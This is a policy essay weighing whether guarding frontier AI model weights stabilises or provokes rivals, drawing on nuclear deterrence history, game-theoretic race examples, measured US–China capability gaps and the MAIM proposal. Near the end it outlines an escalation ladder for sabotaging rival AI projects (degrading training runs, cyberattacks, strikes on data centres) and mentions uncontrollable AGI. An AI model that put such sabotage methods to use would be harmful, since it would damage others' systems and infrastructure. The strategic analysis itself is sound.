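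The same reasoning favours weapons that can destroy cities but not other weapons. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of another 1960 essay, compares two such forces to an exchange of hostages. The submarine missiles of the 1970s came close to this ideal. Jervis explains that they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and that a state hunting for submarines needs anti-submarine equipment, not more missiles. Each side could therefore build as many submarine missiles as it liked without endangering the other side's. Missiles in silos were less reassuring because, although the silo was purely defensive, the missile inside could destroy the other side's silos.

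Jervis argues that when both sides have second-strike forces, the result is much the same as if defence were stronger than attack. Both can be secure at once, and neither has to match every increase in the other's arms, because a state can protect its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival spends on trying to remove it.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin applied these ideas to policy. Members of the incoming Kennedy administration received the book within weeks of the inauguration, Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Schelling and Halperin thought both superpowers were partly "trapped by our military technology" and could cooperate to make an unwanted war less likely. This cooperation did not depend on trust, and Schelling thought rivals might reach an understanding more easily if they admitted their distrust.

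Gavin, a historian, doubts that the theory describes what happened. In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Schelling himself advised Kennedy to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Gavin reads the memo as a call to be ready for a demonstration nuclear strike on Soviet territory, and sees little in it that was stabilising. The United States wanted to defend distant allies as well as itself, so it had reason to both frighten and reassure Moscow. A protected force helps with both, because a government that is sure it can retaliate is able to wait but is also freer to take risks.

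Gavin also finds little historical evidence that modern wars have begun through accidents, surprise attacks or arms races driven mainly by military technology. The attack on Pearl Harbor, which strategists often cited, followed a long political confrontation that both governments knew was likely to end in war. Nuclear war might therefore not have happened even without silos, so the claim that they kept the peace is a strong argument that nobody has been able to test.

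### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads and kills nobody, but it can take away the other side's ability to retaliate. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defined that ability as the power to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet defence that stopped most of those weapons would give the Soviet Union much less to fear from attacking.

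McNamara had privately worked through the opposite case, in which the United States spent $10 billion on missile defence and the Soviet Union did nothing. If the Americans then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die, but Soviet retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans. He thought Soviet leaders would have to add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million. The United States would then have to expand both its defences and its offensive forces, and he expected this build-up to continue for two decades.

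The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, took a different view of missile defence when he met the British Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, and the Foreign Secretary, George Brown, in London in February 1967. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records his disgust at the American argument that offensive weapons were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that a country that built defences without developing its offensive weapons was concerned with defence, and that mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences. But he also said he fully understood that one side's defences would prompt the other to build more offensive weapons.

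In June Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch McNamara explained to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as bemused, why missile defences were destabilising. According to *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, by Read, the State Department's executive secretary, McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would consider the whole arms race but still objected to McNamara's "commercial approach". Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he rejected what he took to be an offer to discuss "defensive systems only". He also saw little hope of progress on arms while the Vietnam War continued.

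In September 1967 McNamara warned publicly that a heavy American anti-missile system would push Moscow to build more offensive weapons. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* notes that he announced a lighter system, aimed at China, in the same speech. Its official purpose gave Moscow no cause for concern, but Rostow (1967) had pointed out in a *Memorandum* to Johnson the month before that it would also protect American missiles against a Soviet attack to a significant degree. A company that secures its model weights against criminals is in a similar position if the same measures also keep out a foreign state.

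Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They also signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles, so the two agreements limited both defensive and offensive weapons, as Kosygin had demanded. The treaty allowed each country two small defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Jervis reports that some strategists who opposed ABM systems for cities favoured them for missile fields, where they would protect the ability to retaliate without making it safe to attack. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

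There is a good case that the critics of missile defence were wrong. A government has a duty to protect its people, and it is strange to call that aggressive. Even some Americans who feared an arms race saw a use for a limited system. In Time's *The Missing Card*, an expert at RAND called the 1967 decision a sound diplomatic move that gave the United States something to bargain with, and Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, hoped it would lead to negotiations. Gavin makes the more awkward point that if second-strike forces were as robust as many critics believed, the Americans should have been pleased to see Moscow waste money on interceptors. He adds that the most thorough study of the nuclear competition, based on still-classified documents, largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for what each side deployed.

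That finding weakens McNamara's prediction of a twenty-year spiral, but it does not show that missile defence is harmless. A country that loses its ability to retaliate is less safe whether or not it builds anything in response, so the argument against missile defence depends on how well the system works. In the 1960s, a large attack could probably have overwhelmed any system either side could build.

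### Guarding warheads and keeping secrets

Nuclear powers also guard their warheads and designs against theft, which appears similar to a laboratory guarding its model weights. Guarding finished warheads seems to have caused little trouble between nuclear rivals. A rival with its own warheads has little use for a stolen one, and a terrorist who stole one could use it against either side.

The United States even tried to help its rivals protect their nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including failed attempts. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.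 Rivals could therefore want each other's weapons to be secure but still be reluctant to give each other's engineers access to them.

Secrecy about how to build the bomb had a much worse reception. In 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb, so keeping the designs secret meant keeping a monopoly. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. In 1946 the Americans presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

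Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, list excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the plan eroded, along with early Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics. Moscow would probably have resented the monopoly even if the Americans had been more open about everything except the designs. But secrecy helped maintain that monopoly, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can also damage the trust cooperation needs.

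Twenty years later, both superpowers were trying to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Guarding nuclear knowledge had divided them when only one had the bomb, but it became a shared interest once both did. Countries without the bomb had less reason to welcome the treaty, and critics have long complained that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

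### Which case fits a guarded model

Theft protection is most like the secrecy about bomb designs, and its effect on a rival should likewise depend on what the rival already has. A government with no frontier model and no prospect of one is roughly where Moscow was in 1946. China is better placed because its companies build capable models, although the best American models still did much better in the comparison on browser flaws. China also has a growing interest in keeping such models away from terrorists, which may make it more tolerant of American security measures.

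Sabotage protection is more like a missile silo. An owner who expects to lose a model to sabotage has a reason to use it quickly, while an owner with a secure model can wait. But silos reduced the pressure to act early only when both sides had forces that could survive an attack and neither could gain much by striking first. AI only partly meets the first condition and barely meets the second.

The weights can survive almost anything, since a backup copy on a disk in a vault is enough to restore them. The computers are much more exposed, because running thousands of copies of a model requires large data centres, which are easy to find. The United States and China have such centres, but few other countries could keep a frontier model running after losing their main sites.

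A surviving model is also a weaker deterrent than a surviving missile. A state could use the model to damage the aggressor's networks, but not to threaten the certain destruction that McNamara had in mind. If a nuclear-armed state is safe from an AI-assisted attack, that is mainly because of its nuclear weapons.

A missile in a silo will be about as useful next year as it is today, but a secret software flaw may become worthless as soon as the target installs a patch. This gives the flaw's holder a reason to strike early. That reason is weaker than it used to be, because an attacker with a model that can cheaply break into hardened networks can use it to look for another way in. But the target may be using its own model to fix its flaws, so the attacker still has reason to strike early.

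Another view is that the advantage of going first comes from deploying a more advanced system before anyone else. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all the mental work that people can. If the system turns out to be uncontrollable, it ruins both players, whoever deployed it. In a simplified version of the argument, let p be the chance of ruin, D its cost to each player and W the winner's prize. The leader expects

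(1 − p)W − pD

while the follower, who wins nothing, expects −pD. The difference between leading and following is (1 − p)W. The cost of ruin has dropped out, so making the catastrophe worse gives neither player a reason to let the other go first. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking.

Tan assumes that the second country to reach such a system loses nearly everything, including its sovereignty. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives a strong reason to doubt that. If a country with a secure second-strike force keeps its independence after coming second, it loses less by coming second and is under less pressure to go first. Nuclear forces would then be making the AI competition less intense, and protecting the model would contribute little to that effect.

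Missile defence also has a counterpart in AI, which is using a model to repair the owner's networks while a rival's stay open to attack. This would let the owner attack with less fear of retaliation in kind. Protecting the model's weights from theft is not itself the counterpart, but it helps to preserve that advantage. As long as the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, though, it loses far less than the Soviet Union would have lost in McNamara's calculation. The rival would have reason to be as alarmed only if the model could help to find its submarines or disable its nuclear command systems.

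Protecting the data centre that ran such a model would then resemble defending a city. Supporters of MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, similarly treat each side's exposed data centres as a source of restraint.

### Where the analogy breaks

Model weights, unlike warheads, can be stolen by copying, which leaves the owner with the weights but without exclusive access to them. The builders of missile silos never had to guard against this kind of theft. Copying also makes mistakes in protecting weights permanent. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, see no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of trained weights after their release. They consider chips the closest equivalent to uranium, because both are physical and come through a supply chain that governments can control. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive,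 and controls on new chips may do little once a capable model is available to anyone who already has enough hardware.

A nuclear missile serves its main purpose, deterrence, while it sits in its silo, whereas people use a frontier model all day. Customers pay for its answers, engineers use it to build its successor, and an intelligence service may use it to look for ways into foreign networks. Silos made it safe for a government to wait rather than launch, and its rival benefited because the missiles stayed unused. Protecting a model from attack gives its owner no reason to stop using it. The rival may have less reason to fear a sudden, desperate attack, but it still faces any espionage the model was already supporting.

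Threats and tools also call for different amounts of openness. A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, so McNamara publicly announced that the United States had 1,000 underground missile launchers and another 656 on 41 submarines. If a model's owner announced the most useful software flaws its model had found, it would help the target fix them. A rival can estimate what a known number of missiles would do to its cities, but it can only guess what is on a secret list of software flaws.

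Private companies build the leading models, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about the dangers of AI. Hatz accepts all these differences but defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the history, but not to conclude that hardened data centres must be stabilising because hardened silos were.

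Schelling warned in 1960 that any judgement that a weapon or safeguard was stabilising could soon go out of date. A satellite that both sides welcomed for its warnings, he wrote, might turn out a year later to be helping an attacker choose targets. His warning applies even more strongly to AI. The nuclear powers had five years to argue between Glassboro and the treaty, but by the time of the Zero Energy test, judgements of what AI models could do to a network were out of date within seven months.

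## Estimate the effect on the race

Nuclear strategists asked whether protecting a weapon made its owner more or less likely to fire it. The most powerful AI models do not exist yet, so protection can also affect how fast governments and companies try to build them.

If a rival can steal the winning model within weeks, the winner's lead does not last long. Preventing theft makes winning more valuable and losing worse, which gives both sides more reason to race. Jordan made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone would invest in it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate all the others, so the incentive to race would be huge. The real world lies between these extremes, and each improvement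 in security moves it towards the second.

Jordan set aside the danger that criminals or terrorists would misuse a stolen model, and accepted that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about such misuse.

### An example with numbers

Suppose two states are competing to build a powerful model. Having it alone is worth 10 to either state, and sharing it is worth 5 to each. A state gets 0 if only the other has the model. Whoever loses the race tries to steal the winner's model.

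If theft succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the winner can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, and the loser 0.8 × 5 = 4. The stake, the difference between winning and losing, is only 2. Suppose that racing (buying more chips, testing less) lowers a state's payoff by 1 and raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The last column shows the expected gain from racing before subtracting that 1.

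| Chance of theft | Winning | Losing | Stake | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1.6 |

Racing is a waste of effort in the first case and pays in the second. If t is the chance of theft, the stake is

10 × (1 − t)

so racing pays whenever theft succeeds less than half the time. The value of sharing the model cancels out, because theft gives it to the winner and the loser alike.

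In the table, both states improve their protection together. If only state A does, state B's chance of stealing from A falls to 20 per cent, while A's chance of stealing from B stays at 80 per cent. A now gets 9 from winning and 4 from losing, while B gets 6 from winning and 1 from losing. The stake rises from 2 to 5 for both, and racing exactly breaks even.

Protecting A's model therefore gives both states the same extra reason to race, because winning is now worth more to A and losing is worse for B. If they are equally likely to win, A's expected outcome improves from 5 to 6.5 and B's worsens from 5 to 3.5, although A has only protected its own model. This is a small security dilemma, and it arises even if A would never use the model to attack.

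### Companies race anyway

Jordan noticed that companies' behavior is hard to reconcile with the argument, which implies that nobody should spend heavily on artificial general intelligence while governments can steal the result. Jordan thought state hackers could almost certainly steal models from any of the three leading companies, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round with the explicit goal of building artificial general intelligence.

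The most likely explanation is that companies compete for customers, and a foreign intelligence service with a copy of a model takes few of them away. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a company if nobody steals its model and 9 if spies do. A losing competitor gets 0 either way, because it can't openly sell a stolen model. On average, winning is then worth 9.2 more than losing when theft is likely and 9.8 more when it is unlikely. With the same costs and odds as before, racing is worth 1.84 or 1.96, so the company races in both cases.

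Companies that publish their weights are an even harder case for the argument. Anyone can copy the weights, which is equivalent to a 100 per cent chance of theft, so the formula gives a stake of zero. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek continue to train expensive models and give the weights away. Jordan found this mysterious too. These companies presumably expect benefits from being near the front that don't require exclusive possession, such as a reputation or customers who would rather pay to have the model run for them.

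The security record of 2025 and 2026 also shows that strong protection did not cause the present race. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly never got beyond SL3 in that time, so they raced even though a powerful state could probably have stolen their models throughout. Nobody has yet seen how strong protection affects a race, and the effect could be different for governments, which care more than companies do about whether a foreign power has the same model.

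### A lead can buy caution

The main argument that protection makes a race safer is that a state sure of its lead can slow down without losing it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, argues that if others can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without falling behind.

Two users of the discussion site LessWrong disputed this. In a short post, tlevin argued that policy for such models needs transparency and security above all, because theft would leave several competitors under enormous pressure to rush. Habryka suspected that security might make the rush worse, because a government that can't steal its rival's model also can't check how good it is. Suppose two sides are equally advanced, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. If that possibility frightens them enough,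 each will invest more to guard against it, then notice the other doing the same and invest more again. Habryka thought the best arrangement might be for major nations to have access to each other's models.

In reply, tlevin pointed out that inspecting a rival's nuclear weapons doesn't give the inspector any weapons, whereas stealing a model to see how good it is gives the thief the model. The thief can also use it to develop a better one. The example above leaves this out because it assumes the race ends once somebody wins. If the race continues, a theft speeds up the thief and gives the leader a reason to hurry.

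The same post works through a case in which Country X has a model that can do 90 per cent of the work of AI research. At full speed, X would need four months to train a much better model and another four to train a superintelligent one. Country Y has a fifth of the computing power.

1. If Y has a copy of X's model, it needs about 20 months for each step. But X is unsure of these figures and thinks Y could finish in as little as five months. X needs eight months itself, so it dares not slow down.
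2. If Y has no copy, it needs about 18 months to build a similar model, and at least 12. X can then count on 12 + 5 = 17 months for a job that takes eight. It could spend more than half its computing power on safety work, and it would have time to negotiate with Y.

This case depends on X using its nine spare months for caution. In the post, tlevin concedes that X might instead try to seize enormous power in secret, and therefore wants transparency as well as security.

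American leaders' statements show little sign of such caution. In August 2026 a White House spokeswoman said the administration was redoubling its efforts on innovation to widen America's lead. President Trump, asked about controls on AI companies, said he did not want to restrict them and suddenly find the country second to China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a slowdown, but one that Washington would coordinate with Beijing, evidently because they do not think their lead is large enough to slow down alone. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune article, says both presidents had rejected the idea.

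A third participant in the LessWrong exchange thought the other two were asking the wrong question, because laboratories will get very strong security at some point and the timing is what matters. Suppose a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, mainly for commercial reasons and with weak security, and China steals it immediately. The US government then locks down the laboratory. Later models are safe from theft, but China can use the stolen model to build its own, and the United States has to race to stay ahead. Strong security a year earlier would have left the United States with a bigger lead and a better negotiating position.

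This is the most persuasive reply to the racing argument, because it describes a path the companies seem to be on. In this account, late protection causes the worst outcome, a theft followed by exclusive possession. The participant also considered that an unprepared government might have to pause development while it built the defences, which would slow the race. But the pause might come too early, before the most dangerous models existed. Habryka answered that protecting weights from a state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, and did not expect anyone to manage it. If that is right, both the benefits and the dangers of strong protection are hypothetical.

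The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Habryka valued access mainly because it would let each country verify the other's progress, and said that much of the benefit would remain if a government could query its rival's best model without possessing it. But it is hard to prove that the rival is offering its best model and has not weakened it for the queries. *Racing to Ruin*, a newer paper by researchers from MIT and Columbia, models two companies developing a technology that could cause a disaster (described in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). It concludes that a slowdown can hold if each company can see some of the other's progress and can regard the other as trustworthy and rational. Isolated networks at SL5 would remove most of that visibility.

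### Rivals who are close behind

A formal model can show when a rival's weakness makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that each want to be first to use a technology that could harm them both. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

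The results depend on how hostile the two states are and how far apart they stand:

| | Laggard is far behind | Laggard is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate hostility | Laggard waits; catching up raises the risk | Laggard waits; catching up raises the risk |
| High hostility | Laggard has little chance even if it cuts corners; catching up raises the risk | Laggard cuts corners; catching up lowers the risk |

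Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if an official might catch them, and those far behind give up. A runner who is slightly behind can still win, but only by cutting a corner. The leader may then also take more risks, partly to finish before the runner behind does something reckless.

Theft is one way for a laggard to catch up, so the model gives a rough guide to when preventing it helps. Protection reduces the shared risk when the rival country is far behind or not very hostile, but it may keep a capable and very hostile rival in a position where cutting corners looks worthwhile. The United States and China are probably nearer to the second case, though Stafford and colleagues do not say how many months' gap counts as close.

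The model of the race doesn't fit stolen weights perfectly, however. In that model, a state that catches up has learned more about the technology, including how to use it safely. A state that steals the weights gets a powerful system without the understanding its developers gained by building and testing it, so it may be more dangerous than one that caught up without stealing. The safest way for a rival to catch up would be to learn about risks and safeguards without getting the weights.

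In the paper's model, making a technology safer can also raise the total danger, because states may respond by deploying a more powerful version than they would otherwise have risked. A government with a secure lead could likewise use it to deploy a more powerful system. Greater hostility, by contrast, either has no effect on the danger in the model or makes a disaster more likely.

### How large the lead is

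Protection can preserve no more than the existing lead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the best public measurement of that lead. It compares closed models, which their owners guard, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models it covers are Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

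AISI got the two ends of the range from different tests. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

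Other measures broadly agree, with some exceptions. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index and finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. But a commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, points out that some tests put Chinese models much further back. Kimi K2, tested in November 2025, could handle tasks of about the same length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. Early reports can also understate the gap. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, but AISI's cyber tests placed it level with older models.

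These figures probably understate the lead that matters most to a rival government. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and the institute warned that its results do not predict whether open models will soon make the same jump. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 browser tasks, which suggests that the gap was wider on the hardest work. American companies also have unreleased models, including the ones that found weaknesses in encryption. Chinese companies may have some too, so the gap between the two countries' best models is unknown.

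Even so, a lead of this size changes the racing argument a good deal. Suppose the values in the earlier example build up evenly over two years, and the loser can build its own equivalent after five months without stealing anything. The winner then has the model to itself for at most five months out of 24. The stake is

10 × (1 − t) × 5/24

Cutting the chance of theft from 80 to 20 per cent now raises the stake from 0.4 to 1.7, rather than from 2 to 8 as before. Racing is not worthwhile at either level of risk. Even if theft were impossible, racing would be worthwhile only if the lead lasted more than a year.

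A short lead also weakens the best reply to the argument. In tlevin's example, country X could relax because Y needed at least 12 months to build a similar model. If Y needed only five, X could count on 10 months for work that takes eight, leaving two months for caution. With a lead as short as the measured one, protection therefore gives rivals little extra reason to race, but also gives the leader little time to be careful.

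This conclusion fails if a lead of a few months can decide the race. A model that speeds up AI research enough could make a five-month lead permanent, making five months of sole possession worth nearly the full 10. People who expect this should take the racing argument much more seriously than people who expect steady progress. So far the measured gap on cyber tasks has been shrinking, but those measurements cover the period before AI did most of the research at the leading companies. Governments' decisions also depend more on what they expect than on these measurements.

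### Copies without a theft

Weight protection blocks one route to a comparable model. Commey lists several others, including independent development, distillation, access through middlemen, and another company's release of something similar. In his model, each route has its own annual success rate. Together these rates make up the baseline of 0.95 per year for states, which means an average wait of about 12.6 months for a substitute.

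The effect of stopping theft therefore depends on how much of the rate theft contributes. If it contributes 0.2 of the 0.95, stopping it leaves a rate of 0.75 and lengthens the average wait to 16 months. If it contributes 0.7, the wait grows to four years. Commey gives no such split, and nobody outside the intelligence services could estimate one with any confidence. For China, which has strong AI companies, 0.2 is probably closer than 0.7. A country with no AI industry would be nearer 0.7, except that it can download whatever others publish.

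Distillation bypasses a model's security completely because it needs only the model's answers. In September, American agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba of distillation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Distillation helps a rival follow released products closely, but it doesn't help with a model that a laboratory uses only internally, which is where strong protection would matter most.

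A company that wants to stop distillation has to restrict its own customers. Anthropic tried this in June 2026, when it built limits into its new model, Claude Fable 5, to keep Chinese laboratories out. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers and that Anthropic made some concessions within days.

Open-weight release is even harder to stop, because the owner of a guarded model can't control what its competitors publish. AISI points out that once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. A long run on the institute's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. If competitors keep catching up at their recent pace, guarding a model's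 weights keeps its present abilities exclusive for about half a year. To stay ahead, the owner has to keep building better models, whether or not it guards the weights.

### How Americans argued for security

Some advocates of weight protection have presented it as a way to win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work by stealing one file, and asked readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Unless laboratories secured their weights, he wrote, they were "just building AGI for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He wanted them to protect their research secrets immediately and to start securing the weights early, because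 doing that properly would take years.

Aschenbrenner's second reason for securing weights, that it is critical for preventing AI catastrophes, would apply even if the United States had no rivals. But the first reason dominates the essay's most memorable passages, and it accepts the objection's first two premises, that the purpose of security is exclusive possession and that the model is valuable because of what it would let its owner do to others. AI Lab Watch, which is mainly concerned with safety, also thinks a solid US lead would improve the geopolitical situation.

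A Chinese official who reads such arguments has little reason to see American security measures as ordinary crime prevention. The arguments don't prove what the companies themselves intend, but they make the reassuring interpretation harder for Beijing to believe, a drawback that their advocates rarely mention.

### What China has objected to

Chinese officials have complained about several American measures, mostly export controls or limits on customers. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg story from August, comes closest to the objection. According to unnamed sources, officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic would not let China use its systems for ordinary purposes. Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's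 Mythos* (2026) contrasts this private worry with China's public campaign for cheap and open AI.

That report supports premise 2, because the officials feared what the model could do. It offers less support for the claim that guarding the weights provoked them, because they wanted to buy access, which a company can sell while keeping the weights tightly secured. A company can also refuse to sell to China while leaving its servers badly protected.

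The American government went further in June, when it told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order came a few days after the models' release, and Anthropic withdrew both, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Suspicion of China may also have played a part. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, says the order followed partly from reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies again, according to South China Morning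 Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

This order was an export control. It restricted who could use the models, including users in allied countries, but did not make the weights harder to steal. Lo (2026) reacted with something close to satisfaction, arguing in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a column in the Hong Kong newspaper the South China Morning Post, that cutting off foreigners would only draw the world's attention to China's open models. GLM-5.2 caused its stir about a week after the order. Chinese developers must have started training it long before, so its release was not a response to the ban, but it showed foreign customers that they had an alternative.

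The angriest official statements came in September, after the American accusations of distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models. The spokesperson accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was milder, crediting China's progress to self-reliance and calling for more cooperation.

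Limits on distillation resemble weight protection because both stop others from copying a model, and in this case the limits did cause a quarrel. But the ministry objected to the public accusation and the threat of sanctions. It did not deny that American companies have the right to limit what their models reveal.

Chip controls provoked a longer and more expensive response. Stafford and colleagues recall that the United States tightened its limits on semiconductor exports in 2022, to stop China's armed forces from using the chips in new weapons, while the Chinese state was investing heavily in making its own. That investment is better evidence of a race than any statement, because it cost so much. But it is evidence about chips, and a government that cannot buy chips has to build factories, while one that cannot steal a model can still train another if it has the hardware.

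ChinaTechNews reports that many in China saw American calls for an AI slowdown as another attempt to preserve the American lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, dismissed the American discussion of AI's dangers as "fear-mongering". If even proposals to slow down meet with this suspicion, tighter security around American models is unlikely to be interpreted more generously.

None of these statements objects to American companies securing their weights as such. This is only weak evidence that China doesn't mind. The companies' security still can't keep out a determined state, so China may have lost nothing yet. A government can also hardly protest that theft has become harder without appearing to admit that it was considering it. Still, the strongest version of the objection, that guarding a model is as provocative as building a weapon, lacks direct evidence from China, the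 rival most likely to provide it.

Beijing's plans support the same conclusion. InternetUA reports that Chinese officials feared Mythos but were not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. They were drawing up sanctions and possible additions to China's lists of restricted foreign companies, to use if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

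## Estimate the effect on sabotage and attack

Besides racing or drawing up sanctions, a government that fears a rival's model can try to stop the project by corrupting its training data, cutting the power to a data centre or, at the extreme, firing missiles at the building. Sabotage protection makes these attacks harder. Whether it also makes them less likely depends on what the attacking government does once the mildest methods stop working.

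### The case for leaving data centres exposed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can already sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects and should preserve that ability. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to counter its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to seek dominance.

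Their example of an escalation ladder runs from the mildest actions to the most severe:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Stealing the model's weights is on this rung too.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on the same sites.
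5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Covert sabotage is attractive because training results are hard to predict even without interference, so the owner of a disappointing model may never learn what went wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. They want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that nobody has to use missiles, and to make clear in advance how they would escalate. They would also put large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep civilians away from a strike.

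Hendrycks and colleagues advise against hardening data centres, partly because they doubt it would work. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and be hard to cool or enlarge. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack the site during the years of construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that even a rumour of such a site could convince a rival that its owner was preparing a bid for dominance. They propose formal understandings not to fortify data centres, citing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a precedent.

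*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes a hypothetical state that keeps working towards superintelligence while others protest, demand transparency and carry out increasingly serious sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if that state responds by hardening its project, the others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and can justifiably consider "sober next steps", which the paper does not specify.

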